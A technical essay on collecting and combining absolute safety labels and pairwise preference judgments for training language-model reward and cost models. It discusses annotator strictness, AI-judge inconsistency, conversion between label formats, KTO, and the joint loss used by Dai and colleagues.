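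Rankings and ratings differ partly because a ranking forces a person who moves one quality up to move another down, so the answers look like trade-offs even if the person sees none. Ratings have the opposite weakness, since a respondent in a hurry can call everything "very important". If annotators give one overall preference per pair of responses, a developer could misread their choices as rankings can be misread, and see a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness whenever an annotator chooses between a more helpful response and a safer one, even if the annotator thinks both are helpful and safe enough.

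Alwin and Krosnick's result is also a reason not to rely on agreement between averages. Two formats can agree well on which of several models is safest, for example, and still disagree about the individual cases a reward model learns from.

### Strict and lenient annotators

Absolute labels also depend on who gives them. If annotator j has a personal threshold tⱼ, the chance that this annotator calls a response with harm u harmful is

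σ(u − tⱼ).

This is a form of the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch developed for educational tests. Suppose a strict annotator has a threshold of −1 and a lenient one has a threshold of 1. The strict annotator labels a batch of responses that all have u = 0, and the lenient one labels a different batch that all have u = 2. Each calls 73 percent of their batch harmful, so the batches look equally bad although the second is far worse. We can't detect this difference from the labels unless the two annotators also label some of the same responses, or a third person labels responses from both batches.

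Chris Kennedy and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to hate speech. About 11,000 American crowdworkers judged 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit by answering ten questions about each, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanised a group or called for violence. A Rasch model then estimated the hatefulness of each comment, the level of hatefulness each question detected, and the severity of each worker. The resulting scale runs from hate speech to speech that defends the targeted group, and a worker's strictness no longer shifts a comment's position on it.

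The correction assumes that a strict annotator is equally strict about everything, which is often untrue of automated judges. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests language models that look up documents before answering, and uses several safety classifiers to judge the answers. In its results, LlamaGuard flagged fewer responses than the other two classifiers it was compared with. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime but more about chemical and radiological weapons, so a single severity number can't describe its judgments. Agreement between pairs of classifiers was only moderate, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.47 and 0.48 for two of the pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

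Judges can also differ in how widely they space their ratings. *StereoTales* (2026) compares how harmful 23 language models and human annotators rated 1,580 stereotypes. For each model, it fits a line relating the model's ratings to the human averages. The intercept reflects the model's severity, and the slope reflects how far apart it places mild and serious cases. The basic Rasch model corrects only for severity. The language models rarely used the highest rating of 5 and disagreed with one another less than people did, so agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they match human standards.

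Survey researchers have a cheaper way to compare standards. In 2004 Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, then asked them to rate fictional people, described in short "anchoring vignettes", on the same scale. The Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than the Mexican respondents did. But they also rated the fictional people higher, and adjusting for this reversed the order of the two countries. The method works only if everyone understands the vignettes in the same way and each person applies the same standard to them as to the real question. The second condition is easier to meet in safety labelling, because the anchors can be ordinary responses that annotators can't distinguish from the rest.

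### Evidence in favour of comparisons

Given these problems with absolute judgments, a developer might decide to collect only comparisons, and some evidence supports this. In *Is It All Relative?* (2011), the psychologists Richard Goffin and James Olson reviewed research on job performance, attitudes and personality. They found that in studies that tested both kinds of rating, comparative ratings tended to be more valid than absolute ones, even though researchers in these fields used absolute ratings almost exclusively. They suggest that people may have evolved to judge others by comparison.

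*UtilityBench* (2026) uses comparisons to measure harm. Its annotators often disagreed about how harmful something was, so the researchers asked them to pick the most and least harmful of several cases and combined the results with a Bradley–Terry model. Pooling more human judgments brought the human ranking closer to a fixed ranking by language models, and pooling more model judgments brought the model ranking closer to a fixed human one. The differences between individuals therefore seem to be partly noise around a shared order.

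Neither result makes absolute labels unnecessary. In Goffin and Olson's "comparative ratings", raters judge a person relative to other people or groups, which gives every rater a common reference point. A choice between two responses to one prompt has no such reference point. A more valid ranking also doesn't show where the safety threshold lies. The evidence supports using comparisons to rank responses and absolute labels to locate the threshold, but this works only if raters judge the same quality in both tasks.

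### Ratings and rankings of language-model responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the first test of this on language-model responses in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected five responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to each of 5,200 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better response in each pair. Human annotators did both tasks for 500 of the pairs. The instructions for both tasks mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. To compare the formats, the researchers treated the higher-rated response as the preferred one and equal ratings as a tie.

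The two formats gave different results for 58 percent of the 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 Turbo judged and 59 percent of the pairs that humans judged. The rate was also high for other models, including 50 percent for GPT-4. These figures suggest that the format matters more than the responses do, but they combine several kinds of disagreement.

| Result | Humans | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats prefer the same response | 27.3% | 14.3% |
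| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only the ratings give a tie | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Only the rankings give a tie | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| The formats prefer opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties account for about three quarters of the human disagreement and 85 percent of the AI disagreement. Many of them are weak evidence about quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most responses a 5 or a 6, so equal ratings were common. In the rankings, it had no option to call a pair equal, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when its choice changed. Those ties are cases where the order of presentation decided the outcome.

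Ties in the ratings also hardly predict ties in the rankings. Among pairs that humans rated equally, 33 percent were tied in the rankings, compared with 30 percent of pairs they rated unequally. Treating ties as evidence of equal quality when training on both formats therefore means training largely on noise.

The two formats can directly contradict each other only when both yield a winner. In those cases, the winners differed 34 percent of the time for human judgments and 38 percent for AI judgments. Unrelated judgments would differ half the time, so the formats agree only somewhat more often than they would by chance. The human figure is based on only about 200 pairs and has a 95 percent interval of roughly 28 to 41 percent.

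People disagree even when the format stays the same, so the format does not explain all the contradictions. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority of three others and found 62.7 percent agreement, counting half a point when only one side gave a tie. Scored by the same rule, agreement between the human ratings and rankings is about 63 percent. Changing the format therefore did not visibly lower agreement more than changing the annotator did. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the comparison across formats used judgments pooled from three annotators on each side. Pooling removes some noise and should have raised agreement, so the format may still have had an effect.

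In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions, and showed the two orders of each pair to different students. The students' verdicts differed for 14.5 percent of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and for 33.2 percent when one model had written all the answers, as in the Alpaca study. These figures include ties, so they are not directly comparable with the 34 percent, but they show how much disagreement can arise without any change of format.

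Thirteen people did the ratings and 13 others did the rankings, so a difference between formats could reflect a difference between the groups. But Bansal and colleagues found signs of a real effect in the annotators' explanations. In one case, the rankers preferred a dense response because they found the other dull, while the raters marked the dense response down because they thought it hadn't followed the instructions. The researchers also tried a third format, in which annotators saw two responses together but rated each from 1 to 7. When converted to preferences, these ratings differed from the single ratings in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. Both formats used the same scale, so this difference would fit Hsee's account, but the single ratings weren't repeated, so we can't tell how much of the 58 percent is noise.

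### AI judges

An AI judge can answer both questions about the same responses without remembering its earlier answers, which removes the problem of separate groups. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that four judges' ratings on a five-point scale conflicted with their pairwise choices in 23 to 37 percent of cases. These conflicts include cases in which only one format gave a tie. When they instead asked for scores on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, conflicts fell to between 15 and 29 percent. Coarse scales therefore explain part of the disagreement, but most of it remained.

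A finer scale helps because AI judges bunch their ratings together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two judges gave even the worse response of a pair an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to judge pairs of good responses to 29 tasks, 50 times in each format. The average ratings within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the models still picked winners. On average, 13.6 percent of choices differed from the one the judge made most often for that pair, though for the typical task only 4 to 6 percent did. A judge can thus consistently prefer one response while rating the two almost equally. The preference may reflect a real difference in quality that the ratings are too coarse to show, or a consistent bias.

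To test for bias, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without changing its content. This reversed about 35 percent of pairwise preferences but only 9 percent of preferences based on ratings. In another test, the judges had to consider only how well the responses followed formatting instructions, and the original and rewritten responses followed them equally well. Judges rating the responses gave both the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases, but judges comparing them as a pair declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent.

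A judge that gave every response the same rating would also pass these tests, because tone would never affect its ratings. The researchers therefore added responses that broke one, two or three of the instructions. When the tone was unchanged, the judge usually identified the better response in both formats. When the worse response sounded assertive and had broken only one or two instructions, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while rating accuracy held steady. In this setting, the judge focused on the question better when rating responses than when comparing them. This conflicts with Goffin and Olson's conclusion, perhaps because a written list of requirements provides a reference point that is missing when people are rated.

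None of these tests concerned harm. Feng and colleagues come closest, because they report results for safety prompts separately. They had 13 AI judges score six answers to each of 650 questions and also compare every pair of answers. For the easier set of answers, the next table gives the share of pairs in which the higher-scored answer also won the comparison.

| Judge | All questions | Safety questions |
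|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 78% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 56% |
| Average of all 13 judges | 64% | 45% |

Twelve of the 13 judges were less consistent on safety than overall. Swapping the order of the two answers changed their pairwise choices about as often for safety (16 percent on average) as overall (15 percent), so unstable pairwise choices don't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that several answers to a dangerous request are refusals, which all get the same high score, but a judge comparing them still has to choose between them. If so, the low figures reflect the same gap as in the cleaning products example, where the refusal and the partial answer share a "safe" label. The study can't confirm this because it doesn't separate ties from reversals.

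Close pairs are the main problem in all these studies. When one model wrote all six answers, the best overall consistency between scores and choices was 42 percent. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such pairs often matter least if the aim is to recover a ranking, since swapping two nearly equal items changes little. That is less reassuring for safety than for leaderboards, because two responses can be close in harm and still lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and a policy in training mostly produces similar responses.

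The newest judge in these experiments dates from 2025, so current models may be more consistent. Feng and colleagues also reduced the inconsistency without using a better model. When a judge first wrote criteria for each question and then applied them to every pair, 16 percent fewer choices changed with the order.

### Collecting both kinds of judgment

Dai and colleagues already avoid several of these problems by having annotators label each response for safety, then compare responses separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69.00 percent for helpfulness and 66.53 percent for safety, against 61.65 percent for a single overall preference. The difference was larger in the researchers' own checks, where they agreed with at least 90 percent of the separate judgments but fewer than 80 percent of the overall ones.

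The annotators behind those results initially found it hard to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as separate, so the team wrote one guide to the categories of harm and another to the two comparisons. About 200 people applied, and 70 passed a test that required 90 percent agreement with the researchers' answers. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 percent of the judgments they checked. This keeps annotators close to the researchers' standard, but it also builds any bias in that standard into the data.

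A developer who wants to train on both formats could extend the scheme as follows.

1. Label single responses before showing any pairs. An annotator who has already seen a worse response may otherwise call a borderline one safe by contrast. Shuffle prompts and keep the share of harmful responses roughly constant, so that a label means the same at the end of a project as at the start.
2. Ask about harm and helpfulness separately, in both formats, and use the same written definition of harm for the label and the comparison. Allow ties in comparisons, and record them separately from cases in which the annotator can't decide.
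3. Mix a fixed set of anchor responses into every annotator's work. They should cover each category of harm and lie near the threshold, because everyone agrees about extreme cases. If the harm levels of the anchors are known, 100 of them give an annotator's threshold tⱼ with a standard error of about 0.2. Repeating some of them later shows whether the annotator's threshold has moved.
4. Have the same people judge a random subset in both formats, with a delay of days between the two, and have them repeat some judgments in the same format. The repeats show how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed, and only disagreement beyond that level counts as an effect of format.

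The delay between labeling and ranking matters because annotators who have just called one response safe and another unsafe will probably rank them to match. That makes the two formats seem more consistent than they are. Dai and colleagues collected the labels and comparisons from the same crowdworkers in sequence, so their data may understate the conflict between formats.

The last step needs a fairly large sample. Suppose people contradict their own comparisons 25 percent of the time when the format stays the same and 34 percent of the time when it changes. A developer would then need about 400 pairs in each condition, all with a clear winner in both judgments, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In the human data of Bansal and colleagues, about four pairs in ten had a clear winner in both formats, so each condition would take about 1,000 pairs. Once the repeats have established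 the level of noise, the Swait–Louviere test can show whether a change of unit explains the remaining disagreement. If it doesn't, the developer should find out what annotators paid attention to in each format before training one score on both.

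## Converting one kind of label into the other

The simplest way to train one model on both kinds of judgment is to rewrite one kind as the other, so that a single loss function applies to all the data. Both conversions discard information, and converting pairs to labels also adds verdicts of "acceptable" that no annotator gave.

### From labels to pairs

A developer can convert safety labels into preferences by pairing each safe response to a prompt with each unsafe one and marking the safe one as preferred. If k of the n responses are unsafe, this gives k(n − k) pairs. Eight responses form 28 possible pairs, but only 7 are usable if one response is unsafe, and 16 if four are. Prompts whose responses all have the same label produce no pairs, so the converted data leaves out the most dangerous prompts, where every response was unsafe, as well as ordinary prompts where every response was safe.

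Mixed pairs are also rarer than the overall share of unsafe responses suggests, because responses to the same prompt tend to have the same label. In the data of Touvron and colleagues, about 44 percent of responses were unsafe. If labels were independent within prompts, 49 percent of pairs would be mixed, but the actual figure was 18 percent. (The pairs that the team excluded may account for some of the gap.)

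Converting safety labels into pairs also multiplies errors. If seven of eight responses are labelled safe and the single "unsafe" label is a mistake, all seven pairs are false preferences. Prompts whose responses are evenly split between safe and unsafe produce the most pairs, so they dominate training unless the developer gives every prompt the same total weight.

Converting binary safety labels into preference pairs loses differences in severity within each class. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 265,000 prompt–response pairs that grades unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help, while severe harm affects whole groups and calls for a national or international response. If a prompt has one safe response and one unsafe response at each level of severity, binary labels yield three preference pairs,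 each comparing the safe response with an unsafe one. The severity levels yield six pairs, but these still don't show how far apart the levels are.

Developers often keep only mixed pairs. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, builds its preferences from the safe/unsafe labels in a smaller release of the same dataset. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used only the 51,166 mixed pairs from this project's more than 300,000 comparisons, because adding same-label pairs made its safety reward model worse on its own test set. On inspection, the two responses in a same-label pair often differed little in safety. Discarding noisy comparisons can therefore help, but a test of clear contrasts wouldn't show whether the model had stopped distinguishing minor harm from severe harm.

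Conversion can discard nearly all the data when the original comparisons were not mainly about safety. *SAFER* (2025) ran a safety classifier on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 161,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and kept only the pairs with a safe preferred response and a harmful rejected one. About 1,300 pairs, or 0.8 percent, remained.

### From pairs to labels

Suppose three responses all explain how to make a poison, and annotators rank A as safer than B and B as safer than C. The ranking gives three pairs. A developer who treats every preferred response as acceptable and every rejected one as unacceptable gets the following labels.

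| Response | "Acceptable" labels | "Unacceptable" labels | Share "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0% |

All three "acceptable" labels are false. Three harmless bread recipes would produce the same table, but then the "unacceptable" labels would be false. In general, if annotators rank n responses, the response ranked i-th is "acceptable" in (n − i)/(n − 1) of its labels. The labels add no information to the ranking, and half of them are "acceptable" whatever the responses contain.

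Real datasets have the same problem. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini label both responses in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. It judged 82.2 percent of the preferred responses unsafe, and only 16.0 percent of the pairs had a safe response preferred to an unsafe one. The opposite error appeared in nearly 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, where 87.2 percent of the rejected responses were safe. The researchers attribute this to annotators rejecting responses for being less helpful.

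The preferred response in a PKU-SafeRLHF pair can be the safer of the two, as intended, and still be harmful, so Kumar and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the dataset's safety labels "effectively inverted". The 82.2 percent also depends on the judge's standard. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system for applying different safety policies, found that a stricter rubric changed labels in this dataset mainly in borderline cases, where a response gave neutral facts that could still help someone cause harm. The curriculum study also doesn't show how much damage the false labels would do, because every method it compares used the cleaned pairs.

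### KTO

Some training methods rely on this conversion when their data come as pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a policy on single responses marked desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The main alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which trains the policy on pairs. Neither needs a separate reward model. Both score a response by how much training has changed its probability,

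r = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the policy and π_ref is the model before this training. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between two such scores, multiplied by a constant β. KTO compares one score with a reference point z₀, and its loss is

λ_D[1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a desirable response, and

λ_U[1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for an undesirable one.

The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer correct for having more of one kind of example. In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. In practice, the algorithm matches each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, averages the scores, and replaces a negative average with 0. All the examples in the batch share this reference point. It reflects how far the policy has moved from the starting model and does not depend on the annotators' threshold for calling a response safe.

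Most public datasets contain pairs, so the team marked each preferred response desirable and each rejected one undesirable. It calls this "a naive assumption" and expects a more careful conversion to work better. If the weights are equal, response B's two labels in the poison example cancel exactly, because its two losses always add up to the same number. Training then makes A more likely and C less likely. DPO also favours A over C, but it can reduce its loss by making both less likely, as long as C's probability falls further. With KTO, the loss on A falls only if the policy makes that harmful answer more likely.

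For general quality, the conversion worked well. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, replacing DPO with KTO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 40.0 to 53.5 percent. Accuracy was still 50.0 percent when KTO was trained on only one response from each pair. On another dataset, judges preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers 60.0 percent of the time with DPO, 65.2 percent with KTO and 63.1 percent with KTO on one response per prompt. Each of these three figures has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so both of KTO's gains over DPO on this dataset may be due to chance.

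Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO copes with noisy data because a response whose score is far from z₀ barely affects training. A mislabelled response that looks very unlike the desirable ones therefore has little effect. This helps with scattered mistakes, but much less when most of the "acceptable" labels are false. The evaluations didn't test that case. They covered maths, code, reasoning and overall quality, with harmlessness as only one part of the quality judgment.

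The team also proves that preferences don't determine the values that KTO works with. Adding the same offset to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change how the responses compare, but it does change those values if the reference point stays fixed. Anyone who splits pairs into labels is therefore choosing an offset for each prompt, usually without realising it.

### Estimating a threshold from pairs

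Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, try to find the boundary from the pairs themselves. They choose the score threshold that misclassifies the fewest preferred and rejected responses across all pairs, then use it to label unpaired responses. A Mistral model trained this way with 1 percent of UltraFeedback did better than strong baselines trained with 10 percent. They also prove that a threshold can, with high probability, separate all preferred responses from all rejected ones if the two sets of scores are far enough apart.

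That condition causes trouble for safety. Suppose two answers about bread have safety scores of 5 and 4, and two about poison have scores of −4 and −5. The winners are 5 and −4 and the losers are 4 and −5, so no threshold separates them. If the scores in each pair were instead 0.5 and −0.5, a threshold of 0 would separate the winners from the losers, but only because the scores would no longer show which prompt has the dangerous answers. The better poison recipe would be marked as a winner, with the same score as the better bread answer.

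### PaTaRM

*PaTaRM* uses pairs to train a language model that writes its own criteria and then scores a single response, usually out of 10. For each pair, the model judges both responses several times. A judgment of the preferred response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and a judgment of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the preferred response's average. The reward is 1.2 for a gap of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger gap. Badly formatted output receives a penalty. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded judgments more likely.

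The researchers compared this with Bradley–Terry models trained on the same data. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks that test whether a reward model scores the better response higher.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety only | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 86.3% | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3% | 87.2% | 78.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, 14B | 89.9% | 87.6% | 70.9% |
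| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2% | 87.8% | 80.3% |

PaTaRM did worse on the first benchmark, much better on the second and about the same on safety. It was also better at picking the best of eight responses from a small model. All of these tests compare responses to the same prompt, so they can't detect a prompt offset.

The reward doesn't reflect absolute levels either, since it depends only on gaps between scores. Scores of 9 and 6 for two poison recipes get the same reward as scores of 4 and 1. Any absolute meaning must come from the written criteria and the model's earlier training. The safety criteria do describe absolute levels, with 7 to 10 for a response that handles the request properly and 1 to 3 for one that fails to.

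Training shifted those levels. On a fixed validation set covering several subjects, the 8B model's average score fell from 7.8 to 6.7 for preferred responses and from 4.5 to 2.0 for rejected ones. The researchers present this as evidence that the model doesn't widen the gap by inflating its scores. But it also means the average preferred response would have passed a threshold of 7 before training and failed it afterwards, although the responses were the same. A developer using such scores as grades should set the threshold on the finished model, using responses with real safety labels.

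### Regression on ratings or on their differences

Experiments that train models on the same data in each format have produced conflicting results about which works better. *Bathys* (2026), which describes a system that searches for information in many steps, got a better model from KTO on labelled attempts than from DPO on pairs built from the same pool. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that score each step of reasoning, found that a pairwise loss produced fewer false positives than a classification loss on the same data.

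The theory of Lee and colleagues in *Pointwise or Pairwise* helps explain why neither format always wins. In symbols, the reward they assume for response y to prompt x is

r(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x),

where f is the part the model can learn and b is the prompt term. Value regression fits each rating, while value-difference regression fits the difference between two ratings for the same prompt, in which b cancels.

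To see what cancelling b achieves, suppose a model predicts harm only from the amount of technical detail in a response. Each extra unit of detail adds one unit of harm, but the baking prompt has b = −3 and the poison prompt has b = 3.

| Response | Detail | Rated harm | Prediction from ratings | Prediction from differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking, first answer | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Baking, second answer | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |
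| Poison, first answer | 1 | 4 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Poison, second answer | 2 | 5 | 3.2 | 2 |

The baking answers are more detailed and less harmful, so regression on the ratings estimates that detail reduces harm. As a result, it selects the more harmful answer to both prompts. More data of the same kind would not correct this bias. Regression on differences removes it, recovering the true effect of detail and selecting the safer answer each time.

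But differencing can increase variance. In one of the paper's examples, a response's value is θ if the response is common and 2θ if it is rare, where θ is unknown. Every rating gives some information about θ, but the difference between two ratings does so only if one response is common and the other is rare. If 2 percent of responses are rare, about 4 percent of random pairs contain one of each. Safety data can have the same problem when harmful responses are rare.

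Simulations with 200 prompts and eight responses to each showed both effects. When b was zero, regression on ratings chose better responses than regression on differences in every run where the data contained any informative contrasts. When such contrasts were rare, regression on differences became the better method as b grew.

The researchers then trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of its responses to 800 prompts, using ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, differencing led to significantly better choices of response to new prompts. With 512, it reduced the average shortfall from the best available response by 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 percent for the three reward models. Few safety datasets have that many labels per prompt.

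### When the prompt term is information

For a developer who needs a safety threshold, the predictions from ratings in the same table are more useful. A threshold of 2.5 on those predictions correctly flags both poison answers and passes both baking answers. On the predictions from differences, any threshold that flags both poison answers also flags both baking answers. The prompt term b was a nuisance for choosing between answers, but it contained nearly all the information needed for a safety threshold.

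A larger model that reads the prompt could learn b, and regression on ratings might then get both the order and the threshold right. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their assumption holds for language models.

A dangerous prompt also probably doesn't add the same amount of harm to every response. As *CourtGuard* notes, PKU-SafeRLHF labels the response, so an exchange can be safe even if the user asked for something harmful. Suppose the refusal, partial answer and full answer about cleaning products have harm levels of 0, 1 and 5, while three answers about bread all have 0. Subtracting each prompt's average gives −2, −1 and 3 for the first set and zeros for the second. Both the refusal and the partial answer now appear safer than the answers about bread.

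The gaps between responses are still useful, because the full answer is 5 units worse than the refusal. If every prompt's set of responses included a plain refusal, and a developer fixed the harm of refusing at 0, the developer could recover the levels of the other responses from the comparisons. The refusal would serve as the reference, like the undistorted image in studies of image quality. This works only if refusing is about equally harmless across prompts, which it isn't when the user has just inhaled the gas and needs first aid.

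### When conversion is defensible

Converting labels to pairs is reasonable when the labels are reliable and the scores will only rank responses to the same prompt, as in GRPO. The developer should keep the original labels, especially for prompts whose responses all have the same label, because a threshold set later will depend on them.

Converting pairs to labels is harder to justify. It makes sense when the preferred responses actually succeeded and the rejected ones failed. The pairs in *Bathys* come close, since they contrast complete, well-supported searches with failed ones. Conversion can also work when the aim is general quality and no one will read the result as a judgment about safety, as in most of the KTO experiments.

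A developer can label both responses in each pair, as Kumar and colleagues did with an AI judge. They kept only the pairs in which a safe response was preferred to an unsafe one, which suited their method but discarded much of the information they had collected. For example, a pair of unsafe responses provides two correct "unsafe" labels and a comparison of severity. Training on all three judgments requires one loss function for the labels and another for the comparison.

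## Training a single score on both kinds of label

Dai and colleagues trained a cost model to produce a single score from both comparisons and labels. The model, a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, gives higher scores to more harmful responses, with 0 as the boundary between safe and harmful.

### The joint loss

Suppose annotators judge response 1 more harmful than response 2 and also label each of them. Let C₁ and C₂ be the two costs, and let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for this pair is

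−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss for the comparison, and the other two are classification losses for the labels. The labels can also be treated as comparisons, each between a response and the imaginary borderline response described earlier, here called y₀, which has a cost of 0 for every prompt. A response with cost C is more harmful than y₀ with probability σ(C − 0) = σ(C). A "harmful" label therefore counts as a judgment that the response is more harmful than y₀, with a loss of −log σ(C), and a "safe" label counts as the opposite judgment, with a loss of −log σ(−C). Each pair gives three comparisons, one between the two responses and one between each response and y₀. Nobody has to write y₀, because the loss uses only its score.

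The full training loss also includes a penalty on the square of each cost, with a weight of 0 in the first round of training and 0.01 in the next two. Without a penalty, the cost of a response that every annotator calls harmful has no upper limit. The team used the same penalty for its helpfulness model, which is trained without absolute labels. In that model, the penalty also determines the prompt offset, because the squares of two scores with a fixed gap have the smallest sum when the scores average 0. That average is arbitrary, but in the cost model the safety labels counteract the penalty's pull towards it.

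Each prompt has three to six responses. Every pair of them enters the loss with both responses' safety labels, so the loss has two label terms for every comparison. If a prompt has six responses, each appears in five pairs, so its label counts five times, even if it is wrong.

### What the loss assumes

The loss assumes equal units (a = b) and a single threshold t for every prompt and annotator. A 90 percent majority therefore corresponds to a cost of 2.2 for a label and a gap of 2.2 between the two responses' costs for a comparison.

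The loss also treats disagreement among the labels as a sign that the response is close to the boundary, even though some of the dissenting labels may be mistakes. Suppose two responses, A and B, are both plainly harmful, but annotators press the wrong button 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that 90 percent of comparisons pick A as the worse one. Fitting the labels alone gives each response a cost of 2.2, while fitting the comparisons alone gives a gap of 2.2 between them. With equal numbers of each judgment, the combined loss is lowest when A has a cost of 3.3 and B has a cost of 1.6. The model then predicts that annotators will label A harmful 96 percent of the time and B 84 percent, although the true figure is 90 percent for both. It also predicts that 84 percent of comparisons will pick A as the worse one, instead of 90 percent.

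Changing the ratio of the units would not help here, because the labels put both responses at the same level. A model with an explicit error rate could fit all three figures.

### Which way each term pushes

During training, each term pushes a cost up or down in proportion to the term's slope. For −log σ(z), the size of the slope is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite judgment, so a term that the model already fits well has almost no effect on the cost.

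The next table gives the forces for three pairs. Positive numbers raise the cost and negative numbers lower it.

| Pair | Response | Cost | Force from comparison | Force from label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful, one safe | harmful | 1 | +0.12 | +0.27 | +0.39 |
| | safe | −1 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Both harmful | worse | 2 | +0.27 | +0.12 | +0.39 |
| | milder | 1 | −0.27 | +0.27 | 0 |
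| Both safe | less safe | −1 | +0.27 | −0.27 | 0 |
| | safer | −2 | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.39 |

In the mixed pair, the comparison and the labels push each cost in the same direction. When both responses are harmful, the comparison and the label both raise the worse response's cost, C₁, but they push the milder response's cost, C₂, in opposite directions. The comparison lowers C₂ with force σ(C₂ − C₁) to separate the two responses, while the label raises it with force σ(−C₂) because the milder response is still harmful. These forces cancel when C₁ is twice C₂, as with costs of 2 and 1. If C₁ is 2 and C₂ is 1.5, the comparison's force is larger and C₂ falls. If C₂ is 0.5, the label's force is larger and C₂ rises.

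The two kinds of label also conflict when both responses are safe. The comparison raises the cost of the less safe response, while that response's "safe" label lowers it. In the cleaning products example, comparing the careful partial answer with the flat refusal pushes the partial answer's cost towards the boundary, while its "safe" label pushes the cost away.

The disagreement matters because same-label pairs are common, making up 82 percent of Touvron and colleagues' safety comparisons. But the model may still fit all the judgments even when the gradients on the milder response's score cancel. When the worse response scores 2 and the milder one scores 1, the worse response's score is still rising, which raises the score at which the milder one's gradients cancel. At scores of 10 and 5, all three losses are close to 0, and the model fits both labels and the comparison almost perfectly.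 If the judgments never contradict one another, the conflict slows training but doesn't stop the model from fitting them all.

A compromise lasts only if something else keeps the costs finite. This could be noise in the judgments, as with the tired annotators, or the penalty on large costs. It could also be the network, which computes every cost from the same weights and so cannot change the costs of two similar responses independently. Real training has all three, so the theory predicts some loss but not its size.

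A pair's ranking can also contradict its labels, as when the labels call only the second response harmful but the annotator ranks the first as worse. If the first has a cost of −1 and the second a cost of 1, the comparison pushes the two costs together with a gradient of 0.88 on each, while the labels push them apart with a gradient of only 0.27 on each. A few such pairs can do more damage than many ordinary same-label pairs, so there is good reason to find and recheck them before training.

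### Weights, repeated labels and margins

A developer can give the safety labels more or less weight than the comparisons. Suppose the worse of two harmful responses has a score of 2. With equal weights, the milder one settles at 1, as above. Doubling the weight on the safety labels moves it up to about 1.5, which raises the predicted probability that it is harmful but separates the two responses less. Halving the weight moves it down to about 0.5, which separates the two responses better but leaves the milder one close to the boundary.

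With equal weights, the comparison cannot push the milder response across the boundary at 0 while the worse one has a positive cost. At a cost of 0, the label pushes the milder response's cost up with a force of 0.5, and the comparison pushes it down with less than that. This protection can fail when comparisons outnumber labels. Suppose a prompt has six harmful responses, five with a cost of 2 and the mildest with a cost of 0. If a developer uses every comparison but counts each label only once, the five comparisons that include the mildest response push its cost down with a combined force of 0.60, more than the label's 0.5. The model then starts to score a harmful response as safe, even though no annotator made a mistake. The loss used by Dai and colleagues prevents this by repeating a response's label in each comparison that includes it.

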